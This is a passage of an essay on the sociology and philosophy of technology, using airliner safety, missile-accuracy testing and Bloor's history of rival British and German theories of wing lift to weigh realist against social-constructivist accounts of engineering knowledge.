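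Their main example was the bicycle. In the 1870s riders sat on top of an enormous front wheel and could easily pitch over the handlebars. Athletic young men enjoyed showing that they could manage it, while many women and older men thought it too dangerous to ride. Klein and Kleinman explain in *The Social Construction of Technology* that, on this approach, different groups may define a working technology differently. John Dunlop's air-filled tyre of 1888 was meant to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the tyre, but they changed their minds when cyclists who used it began to win races.

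In these stories, whether a machine "works" depends on what people want from it and whether it provides that. Cyclists could decide that speed mattered more than comfort, but they had to race to find out that air tyres were faster. Cheap phenol changed who bought Bakelite without making it any harder or more resistant to heat. Pinch and Bijker's approach explains well why one machine spread and another did not, which engineers' theories often cannot do, but it does not explain why a machine has the properties that people end up valuing.

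### Missiles that nobody has fired in war

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked how Americans knew that their nuclear missiles would land close to their targets. The air force test-fired them from California at a lagoon in the Marshall Islands. In a war, they would fly north from silos in states such as Montana and cross the Arctic, where gravity varies in slightly different ways. Crews would launch hundreds at short notice, whereas specialists had weeks to prepare each test.

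A test flight is evidence about war only if someone judges that it resembles a wartime flight closely enough. Any two flights differ in some respects, and no calculation lists all the differences that matter. Supporters of the missiles stressed the similarities, and critics the differences. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, recalls MacKenzie's finding that the engineers closest to the tests, who knew best how many assumptions lay behind the tests, were privately sceptical about what the results implied for real use. In a passage that Loukissas (2006) quotes in *Reading Response*, MacKenzie asked whether anyone who digs deep enough will reach "a solid foundation of technical fact". He answered largely no, since a determined critic can always challenge the assumptions behind another measurement.

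This is convincing about what people know, but it does not follow that accuracy itself is a matter of agreement. If a crew ever fired one of these missiles in war, the missile would land a definite distance from its target, and no committee could change that distance afterwards. Social judgement plays such a large part here because nobody has made the observation that would settle the question.

### Why airliners are harder to explain away

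People make that observation of airliners constantly. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 38.7 million flights in 2025 and 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in which 394 people on board died. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. At the more recent rate, someone who took one flight a day could expect to fly for about 15,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

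Flying used to be much more dangerous. Downer's *Book Review* (2017) of a study of airline safety reports 51 fatal accidents to commercial aircraft in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, there would have been more than 100 fatal accidents a day in 2025, assuming an average flight of 1,000 miles.

These flights are real use, so nobody has to judge whether they resemble it. A sociologist can still point out that officials choose what to count. IATA leaves out test flights and private jets, and it includes accidents only if the damage exceeds a certain cost. But no reasonable change of definition would turn eight fatal accidents into thousands. The success is real, and both realists and sociologists have to explain it.

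### How engineers make aircraft reliable

Engineers first use theory to calculate the greatest load that each part should meet in service, which they call the limit load. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.305 Strength and deformation* (2010) requires an American airliner's structure to carry this load without permanent damage, and 1.5 times as much for at least three seconds without failing. A pilot may pull up hard enough for the wings to bear 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, so the wings of a 300-tonne aircraft must hold 750 tonnes without staying bent and 1,125 tonnes without breaking.

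The figure of 1.5 is a convention, a compromise between safety and weight, and no law of physics determines it. Regulators could have chosen 1.4 or 1.6, but once they have set the figure, they cannot decide whether a given wing meets it.

Regulators accept a theory for one type of structure at a time, on the strength of its record. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.307* allows a manufacturer to prove strength by analysis alone only for the kinds of structure where "experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise it must test the structure under load. FAA's *AC 25.307-1*, guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces the basic intent of this rule to the early 1940s. A similar European rule, EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads*, requires engineers to check their methods for calculating loads against measurements in flight, unless those methods have already been shown to be reliable.

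Testing also has limits. Regulators want a critical system to fail less than once in a billion hours of flight, and Downer notes that one test unit would have to run for over 114,000 years to demonstrate this. Engineers therefore install spares and multiply the failure probabilities. If each of two pumps has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one flight in 100 million. But if something such as a fire disables both pumps on one flight in a million, the true risk is about 100 times the calculated one.

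Nobody can be sure of having thought of every such cause. A flock of birds can stop every engine, as happened to an airliner that came down in the Hudson River in New York in 2009. Engineers test engines by firing birds into them from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because frozen ones lose moisture when they thaw, and they still argue about how many birds to fire, of what kind and how fast, so MacKenzie's problem of similarity arises here too. Downer concludes that tests and models cannot justify a claim about one failure in a billion hours. Yet such claims about airliners have mostly turned out to be right.

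His explanation is that regulators actually judge a new airliner's reliability by how earlier airliners have performed, rather than by tests and models, and make sure that the new one differs very little from them. Manufacturers waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners. When an aircraft does crash, investigators find out why, and engineers change the design.

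The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows why engineers need to judge whether a test piece is similar enough to the aircraft. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, one after about 1,300 flights and the other after about 900, because cracks had spread from the corners of openings in the cabin. Before the Comet entered service, its makers had put a section of the cabin through the pressure changes of more than 16,000 flights. But they had first subjected the same section to about twice the normal pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal around the corners. Nobody realised until the crashes that the test piece was no longer similar to the aircraft.

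Downer uses Concorde as evidence that experience with one design does not carry over to a very different one. Its designers predicted that it would cruise at twice the speed of sound, and it did. But only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights before the type retired in 2003. One of those flights crashed in July 2000, killing everyone on board. An aircraft type that averaged one fatal accident per million flights would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights. One crash is weak evidence, but it suggests that Concorde was much less reliable than ordinary airliners.

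Institutions account for much of the rest of aviation's safety. In 1976 the American regulator set up a system, run by an independent unit at NASA, that let pilots report their own mistakes without punishment. LSE's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) says it receives thousands of reports a month. Without this protection, pilots would have good reason to keep quiet about errors that had not yet caused deaths. Airlines also cannot learn from each other's accidents when no report appears, and IATA found that governments had completed only 63 per cent of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023, with 81 per cent in Russia and its neighbours and 19 per cent in Africa.

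African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, and those of north Asia, including China, had 0.16. These rates rest on only seven accidents and one, and propeller aircraft, which worldwide had about four times the accident rate of jets that year, make up a larger share of African flights. But five-year averages show a similar gap, and the physics of flight is the same in both regions, so differences in airports, maintenance, training and supervision must account for much of the gap. Failures in rich countries can have similar causes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 over Oregon because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, calls this a simple and preventable error, and it involved no mistake about the physics.

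Dawkins was therefore correct that engineers got their sums right, but sums explain less than he suggested. They largely explain how a new type of aircraft can fly as predicted on its first day. An explanation of why airliners crash only once in millions of flights must also include tests to destruction, 70 years of similar designs, and organisations in which people admit mistakes. Those are social causes, but they do not compete with the physical ones, since an accident report makes aircraft safer only if the investigators have found out what really broke.

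### Hacking and Pickering on what could have been different

If realists can accept all this about aircraft, and sociologists can board them without hypocrisy, it is not obvious what they were fighting about. Ian Hacking tried to answer this in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). He thought that both sides had wasted their time on whether the world exists, which hardly anyone in the quarrel denied. He found three real disagreements:

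- **Contingency:** could a science as successful as ours have had different content?
- **Nominalism:** does the world have a structure of its own, or do people supply the structure when they classify things?
- **Stability:** do established theories last because of the evidence, or partly for reasons outside science?

Hacking invited readers to score their agreement with the sociologists on each issue from one to five, with five the strongest. He gave himself four on nominalism, three on stability and two on contingency.

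His main example of contingency was *Constructing Quarks* (1984), by Andrew Pickering, a particle physicist who had become a sociologist at Edinburgh. Physicists believe that protons and neutrons consist of smaller particles called quarks. Without denying this, Pickering said that physics need not have developed in a "quarky" way, and that physicists could have built a different science that succeeded by its own standards. Many physicists think the opposite. Sheldon Glashow, who won a Nobel Prize for work on particle theory, was sure that intelligent aliens would arrive at the same physics as ours.

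Pickering argued that physicists adjust their theories and their interpretations of experiments to fit each other. In the 1960s they sometimes recorded events in which a neutrino, a particle that barely interacts with matter, seemed to hit a nucleus without producing the expected charged particle. They attributed these events to stray neutrons. By 1973 a new theory required such events, and a team at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, announced that the events were genuine. Pickering thought the physicists had changed their interpretation to suit the theory, and could reasonably have kept the old one. But the team had an argument that did not depend on the theory. Matter stops neutrons quickly, so events caused by stray neutrons should have become rarer towards the middle of the detector. The events were spread almost evenly through it, as they would be if neutrinos had caused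 them.

Quarks also make predictions that are hard to adjust. When electrons and positrons collide and destroy each other, they sometimes produce a pair of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, and sometimes a pair of quarks, which turn into a spray of other particles. The theory gives the ratio of the second outcome to the first as roughly

*R* = 3 × (sum of the squares of the quarks' charges),

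where the 3 is there because each quark comes in three varieties. At moderately high energies the collisions can produce five types of quark, two with a charge of 2/3 and three with a charge of −1/3. The sum is 2 × 4/9 + 3 × 1/9 = 11/9, so *R* should be 3.67. A small correction for the force between quarks raises this to about 3.9, which is close to what physicists measured in Hamburg around 1980. A rival theory would have to give the same number.

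Pickering could reply that physicists in his alternative history might never have built that machine but would have had other successes. This is possible, but he did not describe the alternative, so nobody can check whether it would have been as successful. Cushing made a better case for contingency in quantum mechanics, because Bohm had written equations for a rival theory. But Bohm's theory and standard quantum mechanics agreed on every prediction that had been tested.

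Aircraft suggest a similar division. Downer thinks the familiar tube with wings was not inevitable, since designers have proposed other shapes that might be cheaper to fly. People with a different history might have built those and explained flight differently. But to carry passengers across an ocean, they would have needed to predict the load at which a given wing breaks, and their answer would have had to be nearly the same as Boeing's. Explanations of flight have in fact differed, as British and German experts held rival theories of why a wing lifts before and after the First World War.

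## Rival theories of the wing: 1909 to 1930, and Bloor's study of 2011

British and German experts could disagree about the wing because aeroplanes arrived before any theory that explained them. According to Schatzberg's *Why airplanes fly* (2013), the theories of fluids that existed when the Wright brothers flew in 1903 predicted either no lift or far less than real wings produced. This became an embarrassment after 1908, when the Wrights demonstrated their machine around Europe. Louis Blériot flew across the Channel in 1909, and governments began to pay for research on flight.

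David Bloor's 600-page book *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* describes the dispute that followed (Bloor 2011). An aerofoil is the cross-sectional shape of a wing. Phrenology was an easy test for the strong programme because hardly anyone now believes in it. The wing is harder because engineers still use the theory that won and can compare its predictions with forces they measure.

### A wing in a fluid without friction

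Air has a little internal friction, or viscosity, because neighbouring layers that move at different speeds drag on each other. Newton's second law, applied to a small piece of air, gives the Navier–Stokes equation:

ρ(∂**v**/∂*t* + **v**·∇**v**) = −∇*p* + μ∇²**v**

The left side is the density of the air, ρ, times its acceleration, where **v** is its velocity. The right side is the push from differences in pressure, *p*, plus the drag of the neighbouring air, which depends on the viscosity, μ. In 1909 nobody could solve this equation for the flow round a wing.

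Mathematicians had made more progress with an "ideal fluid", in which μ is zero. But in 1752 Jean d'Alembert had published a proof that a body moving steadily through an ideal fluid meets no resistance. The fluid parts in front of the body and closes up behind it, and the fluid behind pushes the body forwards as hard as the fluid in front pushes it back.

In the simplest flow there is no lift either. When a flat plate is tilted slightly upwards into the wind, some air from below rushes up round the front edge, which lowers the pressure above the front of the plate. In an ideal fluid, air also rushes up round the rear edge, which lowers the pressure below the rear by the same amount. The two effects twist the plate but do not lift it.

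### Dead air or circulation

In 1876 the Cambridge-trained physicist Lord Rayleigh found a way to get a force on the plate from an ideal fluid. He supposed that the air breaks away at both edges and leaves a region of dead air behind the plate, at the same pressure as the air far away. The moving air then presses harder on the lower face than the dead air does on the upper face.

Engineers usually divide the force on a wing by ½ρ*V*²*S*, where *V* is its speed through the air and *S* its area. The result is a coefficient that they can use for wings of different sizes and speeds. For a plate tilted at an angle α, Rayleigh's flow gives

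2π sin α / (4 + π sin α).

In the rival theory, air flows along both faces of the wing but moves faster above it than below. Faster air has a lower pressure, so the wing rises. If you go once round the wing and add up the speed of the air along your path, counting it as negative where the air moves against you, you get a total that physicists call the circulation, Γ. In this theory it is not zero. The flow is easy to calculate because it is the sum of a straight stream and a circular one, though no air has to travel in a circle round the wing.

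Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who also built cars, worked out the idea in the 1890s, though mostly in words. Wilhelm Kutta in Munich calculated the lift of a curved plate in 1902, and Nikolai Joukowski in Moscow published a general law in 1906. For each metre of wing,

lift = ρ*V*Γ.

This law does not determine the size of the circulation. Kutta chose the one value at which the air leaves the rear edge smoothly instead of rushing round it. For a flat plate of width *c*, that value is Γ = π*cV* sin α. The lift per metre is therefore πρ*cV*² sin α, and dividing this by ½ρ*V*²*c* gives a lift coefficient of 2π sin α.

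### Lift at 5 degrees

The two theories differ by a factor of about four for a plate at 5 degrees. Since sin 5° is 0.0872, Rayleigh's coefficient is 0.548/4.274, or about 0.13, and the circulation theory gives about 0.55.

The second figure is for a wing that goes on for ever. Near the tips of a real wing, air from the high pressure below escapes round the ends to the low pressure above, and it leaves a vortex trailing behind each tip. During the war Ludwig Prandtl, at Göttingen, worked out how these vortices affect the wing. They make the air around it sink slightly, so it meets the air at a smaller angle. If the lift is spread along the span in the most efficient way, the angle shrinks by *C*/(π*A*), where *C* is the lift coefficient and *A* the aspect ratio, the span divided by the average width. Solving for *C* gives

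*C* = 2π sin α / (1 + 2/*A*).

With an aspect ratio of 6, the lift coefficient is 0.548/1.333, or about 0.41. The wing behaves as if its angle were 3.75 degrees instead of 5.

Suppose that this wing has an area of 20 square metres and flies at 50 metres per second near the ground, where a cubic metre of air weighs about 1.225 kilograms. Then ½ρ*V*²*S* is 30,625 newtons, and each coefficient gives a force:

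| | Coefficient | Force in newtons | Mass it could hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal fluid, no circulation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rayleigh's dead air | 0.13 | 3,900 | 400 kg |
| Circulation, endless wing | 0.55 | 16,800 | 1,710 kg |
| Circulation, with Prandtl's correction | 0.41 | 12,600 | 1,280 kg |
| Scaled up from Langley's measurement | 0.38 | 11,600 | 1,180 kg |

The last row comes from experiments that the American astronomer Samuel Langley published in 1891. He fixed flat plates to a long rotating arm and found how fast they had to move to support their own weight. A plate measuring 30 inches by 4.8, weighing 500 grams and tilted at 5 degrees, needed a speed of 15.2 metres per second, which implies a lift coefficient of about 0.38. Langley's plate was small and his apparatus crude, but this result is within about 10 per cent of the value given by Prandtl's formula and is three times the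 value given by Rayleigh's.

Prandtl's theory also explained a new kind of drag. The wing has to keep supplying energy to the vortices behind it, so it would need about 270 newtons of thrust even without friction. Long, narrow wings lose less energy this way. His team at Göttingen measured seven rectangular wings with aspect ratios from 1 to 7, then used the theory to convert all the results to an aspect ratio of 5. The measurements had been widely scattered, but after the conversion nearly all of them lay on one curve.

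### Why Cambridge objected

Britain's experts sat on the Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which the government set up in 1909 with Rayleigh as its president. They soon gave up his theory, because measurements of the pressure on model wings showed that most of the lift comes from suction on the upper face, where his theory predicted dead air and no suction. But they resisted the circulation theory for more than ten years.

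They had a serious objection. In 1869 Lord Kelvin had proved that in an ideal fluid the circulation round a loop of fluid never changes as the loop moves. Before an aeroplane starts to move, the air is still and the circulation is zero, so in an ideal fluid the circulation would stay at zero. Kutta and Joukowski had calculated the lift by assuming an ideal fluid with circulation, which such a fluid could never acquire from rest. A review of Bloor's book in *Flying*, an American magazine for pilots, describes circulation as "mathematically illegal" for the Cambridge men. Starr (2011), reviewing *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, agrees that the committee had good reason to reject the theory.

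The British thought they should start from the Navier–Stokes equation, since real air has viscosity. They also wanted a theory that covered stalling, when a wing tilts too steeply and suddenly loses much of its lift. Both demands were reasonable, but nobody at the time could meet them.

Their position was not entirely consistent, though. Rayleigh's flow also assumed an ideal fluid, and Kelvin had complained in 1894 that its surfaces between moving and dead air were physically unrealistic. Rayleigh had himself used circulation in 1877 to explain why a spinning tennis ball swerves. Unlike a wing, the ball spins, and so could perhaps drag the air round with it.

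### Why Göttingen did not mind

Prandtl knew Kelvin's theorem too, and he had a partial answer to it in *Motion of Fluids with Very Little Viscosity* (Prandtl 1904), which introduced what he later called the boundary layer. Air touching a wing sticks to it, and the air's speed relative to the wing rises from zero to nearly its full value within a thin layer. Viscosity has a large effect inside this layer but very little outside it.

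On a wing 1.8 metres wide at 50 metres per second, the boundary layer grows from almost nothing at the front to about three centimetres thick at the back. When the wing starts to move, air briefly rushes round the rear edge. The boundary layer cannot make this turn and rolls up into a vortex, which stays behind as the wing moves off. The wing is left with an equal circulation in the opposite direction, so the total circulation around a large loop enclosing both is still zero, as Kelvin's theorem requires. Prandtl's group photographed such vortices in a water channel.

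This account was a sketch, not a solution of the Navier–Stokes equation. Prandtl acknowledged the shortcut in *Applications of Modern Hydrodynamics to Aeronautics*, a report he wrote for the American government's aeronautics committee soon after the war. He explained that viscous forces are usually tiny compared with the forces needed to accelerate the air, so neglecting them seems justified as a first approximation. He added that anyone who refused to neglect them would have to do without mathematics, except in a few very simple cases.

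He also aimed for less than the British did. According to *Flying*, he concentrated on the small range of angles at which pilots actually fly and left stalling aside.

### How the British came round

British experts could have read Kutta and Joukowski before the war, and Lanchester had published his theory in English in 1907. Prandtl's work on wings with tips reached British experts only after 1918. Hermann Glauert, a Cambridge graduate at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, visited Göttingen soon afterwards and became the theory's main advocate in Britain. Glauert, whose father was German, could read the papers easily.

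Glauert answered the objection about viscosity by pointing out that a fluid with extremely little viscosity need not behave like a fluid with none. *Misunderstanding Flight Part 2* (2023) illustrates this with the formula *y* = *ax*² + *x* + 1. At *x* = −2,000, *y* is 2,001 if *a* is 0.001, but −1,999 if *a* is zero. However small a positive *a* is, its curve is far from the curve for zero if you go far enough to the left. Similarly, a very small viscosity in air is enough to create the boundary layer, and so the circulation. Engineers can then use the equations for an ideal fluid outside the layer, provided they add the circulation themselves.

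The British also tested the theory themselves. At the National Physical Laboratory, L. W. Bryant and D. H. Williams put a wing right across a wind tunnel, so that it had no free tips, and measured the speed and direction of the air at many points around it. They found nearly the same circulation round loops of different sizes, and it agreed closely with the lift. G. I. Taylor, a Cambridge physicist who had dismissed the circulation theory in a prize essay of 1914, added a note on why the connection between lift and circulation should hold in viscous air. In a referee's report for the Royal Society, Chapman (1925) recommended publishing the note in full.

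In 1925 Richard Southwell told the Royal Aeronautical Society that they had "next to no idea" why an aerofoil lifts. Prandtl's theory could by then predict the lift of a wing to within a few per cent, but Southwell meant, correctly, that nobody had derived lift from the Navier–Stokes equation. In another referee's report, Southwell (1927) recommended a paper by Arthur Fage that compared the flow of real air round an aerofoil with that of an ideal fluid. Glauert's textbook on Prandtl's theory had appeared in 1926, and in 1927 Prandtl came to London to lecture on how vortices form in fluids of small viscosity, the question that had troubled his hosts.

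### Bloor's two traditions

*Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's description of the research behind Bloor's book, says that the British knew of the German idea and found it unattractive. It therefore rejects the simplest explanation of the dispute, that the Germans had a good idea and the British did not. Something about the two groups must have made them judge the idea differently.

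Bloor attributed the difference to their training. Most of the British theorists had excelled in the Mathematical Tripos, Cambridge's notoriously hard mathematics examination. They learned from it to treat physics as deducing consequences from true and general equations. The leading Germans came from technical colleges, where they had learned "technical mechanics". Engineers in this tradition judged mathematics partly by whether it helped them design something, and they were used to replacing an exact equation with a rougher one they could solve. Felix Klein, the mathematician who in 1918 asked for research to serve industry, had brought Prandtl to Göttingen from the technical college at Hanover in 1904.

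Politics helped decide which tradition Britain relied on. The war minister, Richard Haldane, distrusted inventors and what he saw as mere trial and error. In December 1908 he told a government committee that he had just been in Cambridge to discuss flight with the mathematician George Darwin. The following year he met the Wright brothers and declined to buy their aircraft. Bloor thinks the refusal was defensible, since the Wright machine was so unstable that its pilot could do little except keep it in the air. Haldane wanted scientists to solve the fundamental problems first, and believed he was following the German example. He had studied at Göttingen, but his model was a state physics institute in Berlin, not the technical colleges.

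This was an external influence on who worked on the problem and, through them, on which theory the experts accepted. Wartime hostility to Germany may have added to it. Bloor took the title of one chapter from the remark "We have nothing to learn from the Hun". But that hostility can't explain why British theorists ignored Lanchester, an Englishman, before the war.

Lanchester is good evidence for Bloor. He worked in the same country as the Cambridge theorists and sat on the same committee, but he had trained at a technical school. Glauert is harder for Bloor to explain, because he had the Cambridge training and still accepted the circulation theory. However, he worked at Farnborough among people who designed and flew aircraft, so his daily work may have influenced him more than his degree did. There are only two national groups to compare, and they differed in training, employers and language,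 so a historian cannot cleanly separate these causes.

Bloor also kept to his rule of symmetry. As Schatzberg notes, he used social causes to explain both the British failure and the German success, attributing the success to a tradition too. Some engineers admired the book. John D. Anderson, who wrote one of the standard textbooks on aerodynamics, called it a masterpiece.

### "Relativism at 30,000 Feet"

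In his 2008 essay "Relativism at 30,000 Feet", Bloor had already used the wing to answer Dawkins's charge of hypocrisy. The essay opens *Knowledge as Social Order* (Mazzotti 2016), a collection in honour of Barry Barnes. Bloor agrees with Dawkins that it is silly to say science is no truer than a myth. He replies mainly to the philosopher Christopher Norris, who had used Dawkins's remark against the strong programme in 1997.

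Bloor starts with how people learned to fly. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, built gliders in the 1890s and recorded how they behaved, until he died in a glider crash. The Wrights studied his results and tested model wings in a small wind tunnel. Bloor wants to explain this kind of learning by natural causes, as psychologists explain how a rat learns a maze, and he thinks that institutions learn, as individuals do. Such an explanation doesn't cast doubt on what people have learned, just as explaining how vision works doesn't cast doubt on whether people can see.

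He then argues that everybody has to choose between relativism and absolutism. Absolute knowledge would have to resemble God in being perfect, unchanging and independent of all circumstances. Theories of the wing, by contrast, are approximate and limited in scope, and they contain useful fictions. Opponents of relativism must therefore explain how mortal engineers acquired something absolute, a problem like the one theologians have with the incarnation. Bloor also thinks that critics confuse relativism with idealism, the view that the world depends on minds. The sight of the ground from 30,000 feet may refute idealism, but a relativist can accept that the ground exists independently of minds.

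He is right about idealism, but his choice between relativism and absolutism confuses whether a statement is approximate with whether it is true only for some people. "This wing lifts between 11,000 and 13,000 newtons at 5 degrees" is approximate, and in the example above it is true for a British physicist, a German engineer and a passenger who has heard of neither. Dawkins needs claims like this one to hold for everybody, but he doesn't need them to be perfect or eternal.

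Bloor might answer with the physicist Philipp Frank, Einstein's successor in Prague. Bloor told Briatte that Frank's 1951 book on relativism was "absolutely spot on target". Frank modelled his relativism on the theory of relativity, in which the length of a rod depends on how fast the observer is moving relative to it. A statement about the rod's length is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies the observer, but then every other observer can calculate that length and get the same answer. Physicists who add such details make a claim that holds more widely, so the comparison helps the realist at least as much as it helps Bloor.

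### Norris and Bloor

Norris (2014) returned to the argument after Bloor's longer book appeared. *What Strong Sociologists can Learn from Critical Realism*, his long article, treats the book as the crowning statement of the strong programme. Norris criticises the book but values the amount of scientific and historical detail Bloor collected. He sides with critical realists, who insist on separating what exists from what people know about it. They accuse sociologists of replacing questions about the world with questions about belief.

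In *Reply to Christopher Norris* (2014), Bloor complains that Norris misread symmetry as "parity of esteem", as if anyone who explains two theories in the same way must think them equally good. He adds that "realism" has several senses, and that a sociologist of knowledge can be a realist in some of them.

Bloor clearly has the better argument about parity of esteem. Collins, whom Norris had also attacked, illustrates the point with religion. Most Catholics in Ireland believe that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ during Mass, and most Protestants believe that they do not. A sociologist can trace both beliefs to upbringing, and one of them may still be true.

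But Collins offers historians too few choices. He thinks that if they explain one side of a dispute by upbringing and the other by the facts, they must suppose that the second side could perceive the facts directly. Nobody directly perceives the lift coefficient of a wing. Bryant and Williams needed training to find the circulation, but they found it by adding up measurements taken at many points, which is neither upbringing nor direct perception. Everyone in the dispute had access to their result, and British opinion moved towards the German theory afterwards. A historian can cite the result without giving up symmetry, since the same sort of evidence had earlier turned British experts against Rayleigh's theory of dead air.

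Norris's worry about replacing the world with beliefs has more force when we ask why the theory worked. Their training explains why Göttingen's engineers were willing to try a theory with a false assumption in it, but not why the wing then lifted as much as they had calculated. An engineer who liked useful approximations could have found Rayleigh's formula just as easy to use, but would have had to discard it because it predicted only a third of the actual lift.

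### Known falsehoods

In the last chapter of the book, in passages that Johnson (2012) quotes, Bloor writes that "the enigma of the aerofoil is the enigma of all knowledge." For him, the enigma is that Prandtl's side succeeded through "the deliberate use of known falsehoods in artful balance with accepted truths". He agrees with those who see the aeroplane as a symbol of the truth of science, but asks whether they know what they are saying.

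This is a better challenge to realists than anything in the 2008 essay. The no-miracles argument is an inference from successful predictions to approximate truth. This theory made excellent predictions even though its own supporters knew that one of its assumptions was false, whereas the people who used caloric theory believed in caloric.

But physicists can now largely explain why the false assumption that air has no friction works. Air has so little viscosity that, at an angle of attack of 5 degrees, friction matters only in a boundary layer a few centimetres thick. Leaving friction out therefore changes the lift very little. Physicists can also predict from this when the assumption will fail. At around 15 degrees, the boundary layer separates from the upper surface of a typical wing and the lift drops, while the value given by the formula 2π sin α keeps rising. Someone who believed that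 air has no friction would have no reason to expect this drop, but engineers know about the friction and so can use the assumption safely.

Bryant and Williams measured the circulation, so it was not one of the theory's falsehoods. A selective realist can therefore believe that air circulates round a wing and that lift depends on this circulation, while rejecting the claim that air is frictionless. She does not need hindsight to make this distinction, because Prandtl had identified which part of the theory was an approximation before its main successes.

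The outcome is evidence against the idea that each tradition could have kept its own theory indefinitely. By about 1926 British experts were using the German theory, although they had trained differently and their country had recently been at war with Germany. Lanchester, Kutta and Joukowski had also arrived at the idea of circulation largely independently, in three countries. This makes it hard to believe that a successful science of flight could have developed without that idea, at least for predicting lift. Bloor could point out that all three worked in or near technical schools, so this convergence does not refute his explanation of who finds such a theory attractive.

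His explanation is strongest on the delay. The British theorists were right that nobody had derived circulation from the Navier–Stokes equation, but they let this stop them from using a theory that gave the correct forces. Their training had taught them to expect more from an explanation than engineers with a different training did. According to Starr, designers outside Germany kept using thin, deeply curved wings throughout the war, although these were inefficient and structurally weak. Their aircraft still flew. *Flying* notes that manufacturers built tens of thousands of aeroplanes without worrying about why wings worked, so the flights were not evidence for either theory.

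### Lift today

Newspapers and magazines still report from time to time that nobody understands how wings work. *Misunderstanding Flight Part 2* traces the confusion mainly to plausible reasoning that leads to false conclusions, and to people expecting invisible air to behave like visible water. Many people have also learned at school that air passing over the curved top of a wing has further to go and must move faster to meet the air that went underneath. Nothing makes the two streams meet, and the air above reaches the back first. When lecturers at an Australian university asked new students in 2021 and 2023 for their preferred simple theory of lift, the school explanation was the most common answer.

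People also argue about whether a wing rises because the pressure is lower above it or because it pushes air downwards. Unlike Rayleigh's and Prandtl's theories, these two explanations are compatible. Physicists can likewise analyse a pendulum by the forces on it or by its energy, and having two methods does not make its motion mysterious.

Specialists can now do what the Cambridge theorists wanted and solve versions of the Navier–Stokes equation, by computer, for the air round a whole aircraft, including its viscosity. Designers usually approximate the smallest eddies with a model that they have adjusted to fit experiments. Specialists have also kept the older theory. NASA's *Classical Aerodynamics* (1979) reprinted the most important early papers, with Prandtl's report first, and its preface describes their explanations as often clearer than any written since.

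Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported OpenAI's computer-checked proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) described a heavily AI-assisted proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge that this can happen with no outside force. Real air cannot move infinitely fast, so if it ever began to flow in one of these ways, it would have to depart from the equations. Even so, engineers do not have to redesign wings because of these proofs.

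### Tired pilots

Bloor has since studied a case in which the evidence did not produce agreement as easily. Bloor (2025), in *The Cambridge Cockpit and the Paradoxes of Fatigue, 1940–1977*, describes how psychologists at Cambridge turned a Spitfire cockpit into a flight simulator in their laboratory during the Second World War. Frederic Bartlett and Kenneth Craik tested Royal Air Force pilots in it. The pilots performed worse as they tired, and Bartlett thought that they could still make each movement correctly but mistimed it. The experiments seemed to confirm dramatically that fatigue was dangerous.

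Then a study of actual landing accidents found that fatigue had hardly any effect. If fatigue made pilots as clumsy as it did in the laboratory, crews returning from long bombing raids should have crashed much more often than crews returning from short ones.

Both results could be correct. A tired pilot may concentrate harder on a landing that could kill him than on a simulated one. Accident records also reveal only large effects, because accidents are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one landing in 200 ends in an accident and that fatigue raises the risk by a tenth. To have a good chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need records of more than 300,000 landings by rested pilots and as many by tired ones. But an effect that small might not matter much to an air force.

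The Cambridge psychologists defended their experiments by arguing that real flying conditions could hide fatigue. This may be true, but it makes their theory harder to test, because a lack of accidents no longer counts against it. German researchers studied the limits of the body with centrifuges and low-pressure chambers, and Americans compared the records of large groups. As with the wing, each country's researchers used the methods they had learned. But Prandtl's critics could measure a wing's lift in a tunnel and expect much the same lift in the air, while nobody could be sure that a tired man in a laboratory was tired in the same way as a pilot flying home from Germany.

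## Can a realist accept sociological explanations? The debate from 1988 to 2017

Bloor explained Göttingen's acceptance of the circulation theory by how its engineers had trained, and his explanation gives no reason to doubt the theory. Since 1988, several philosophers have argued that realists can likewise accept most sociological explanations without doubting the theories involved. Whether they can depends partly on what makes a belief justified.

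### Reasons and reliability

In 1988 the philosopher David Papineau asked whether the sociology of science discredits science. The philosopher Martin Kusch explains why many people would say it does. They follow Descartes in thinking that a belief is justified only if the believer has good reasons for it and is aware of them, and they regard scientists as models of good reasoning. On this view, if political interests helped to produce a successful theory, even the best scientists do not reason as they should.

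Papineau preferred reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show this. The American philosopher Robert Brandom describes an expert who can tell Toltec pottery from Aztec pottery at a glance but cannot say how. If her microscope and chemical tests nearly always confirm her judgement, a reliabilist would say she knew a fragment was Toltec before she tested it.

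On this view, a social cause discredits a scientific belief only if it makes the process behind the belief unreliable. Suppose one laboratory repeats a rival's experiment because its director dislikes him, while another throws away results that are unfavorable to its sponsor's product. Both act from social motives, but the director has to find a real mistake to embarrass his rival, whereas the sponsored laboratory will report that the product works whether it does or not. Papineau granted that science would be unreliable if social factors alone produced scientists' beliefs, but he denied that the sociologists' case studies had shown that they do.

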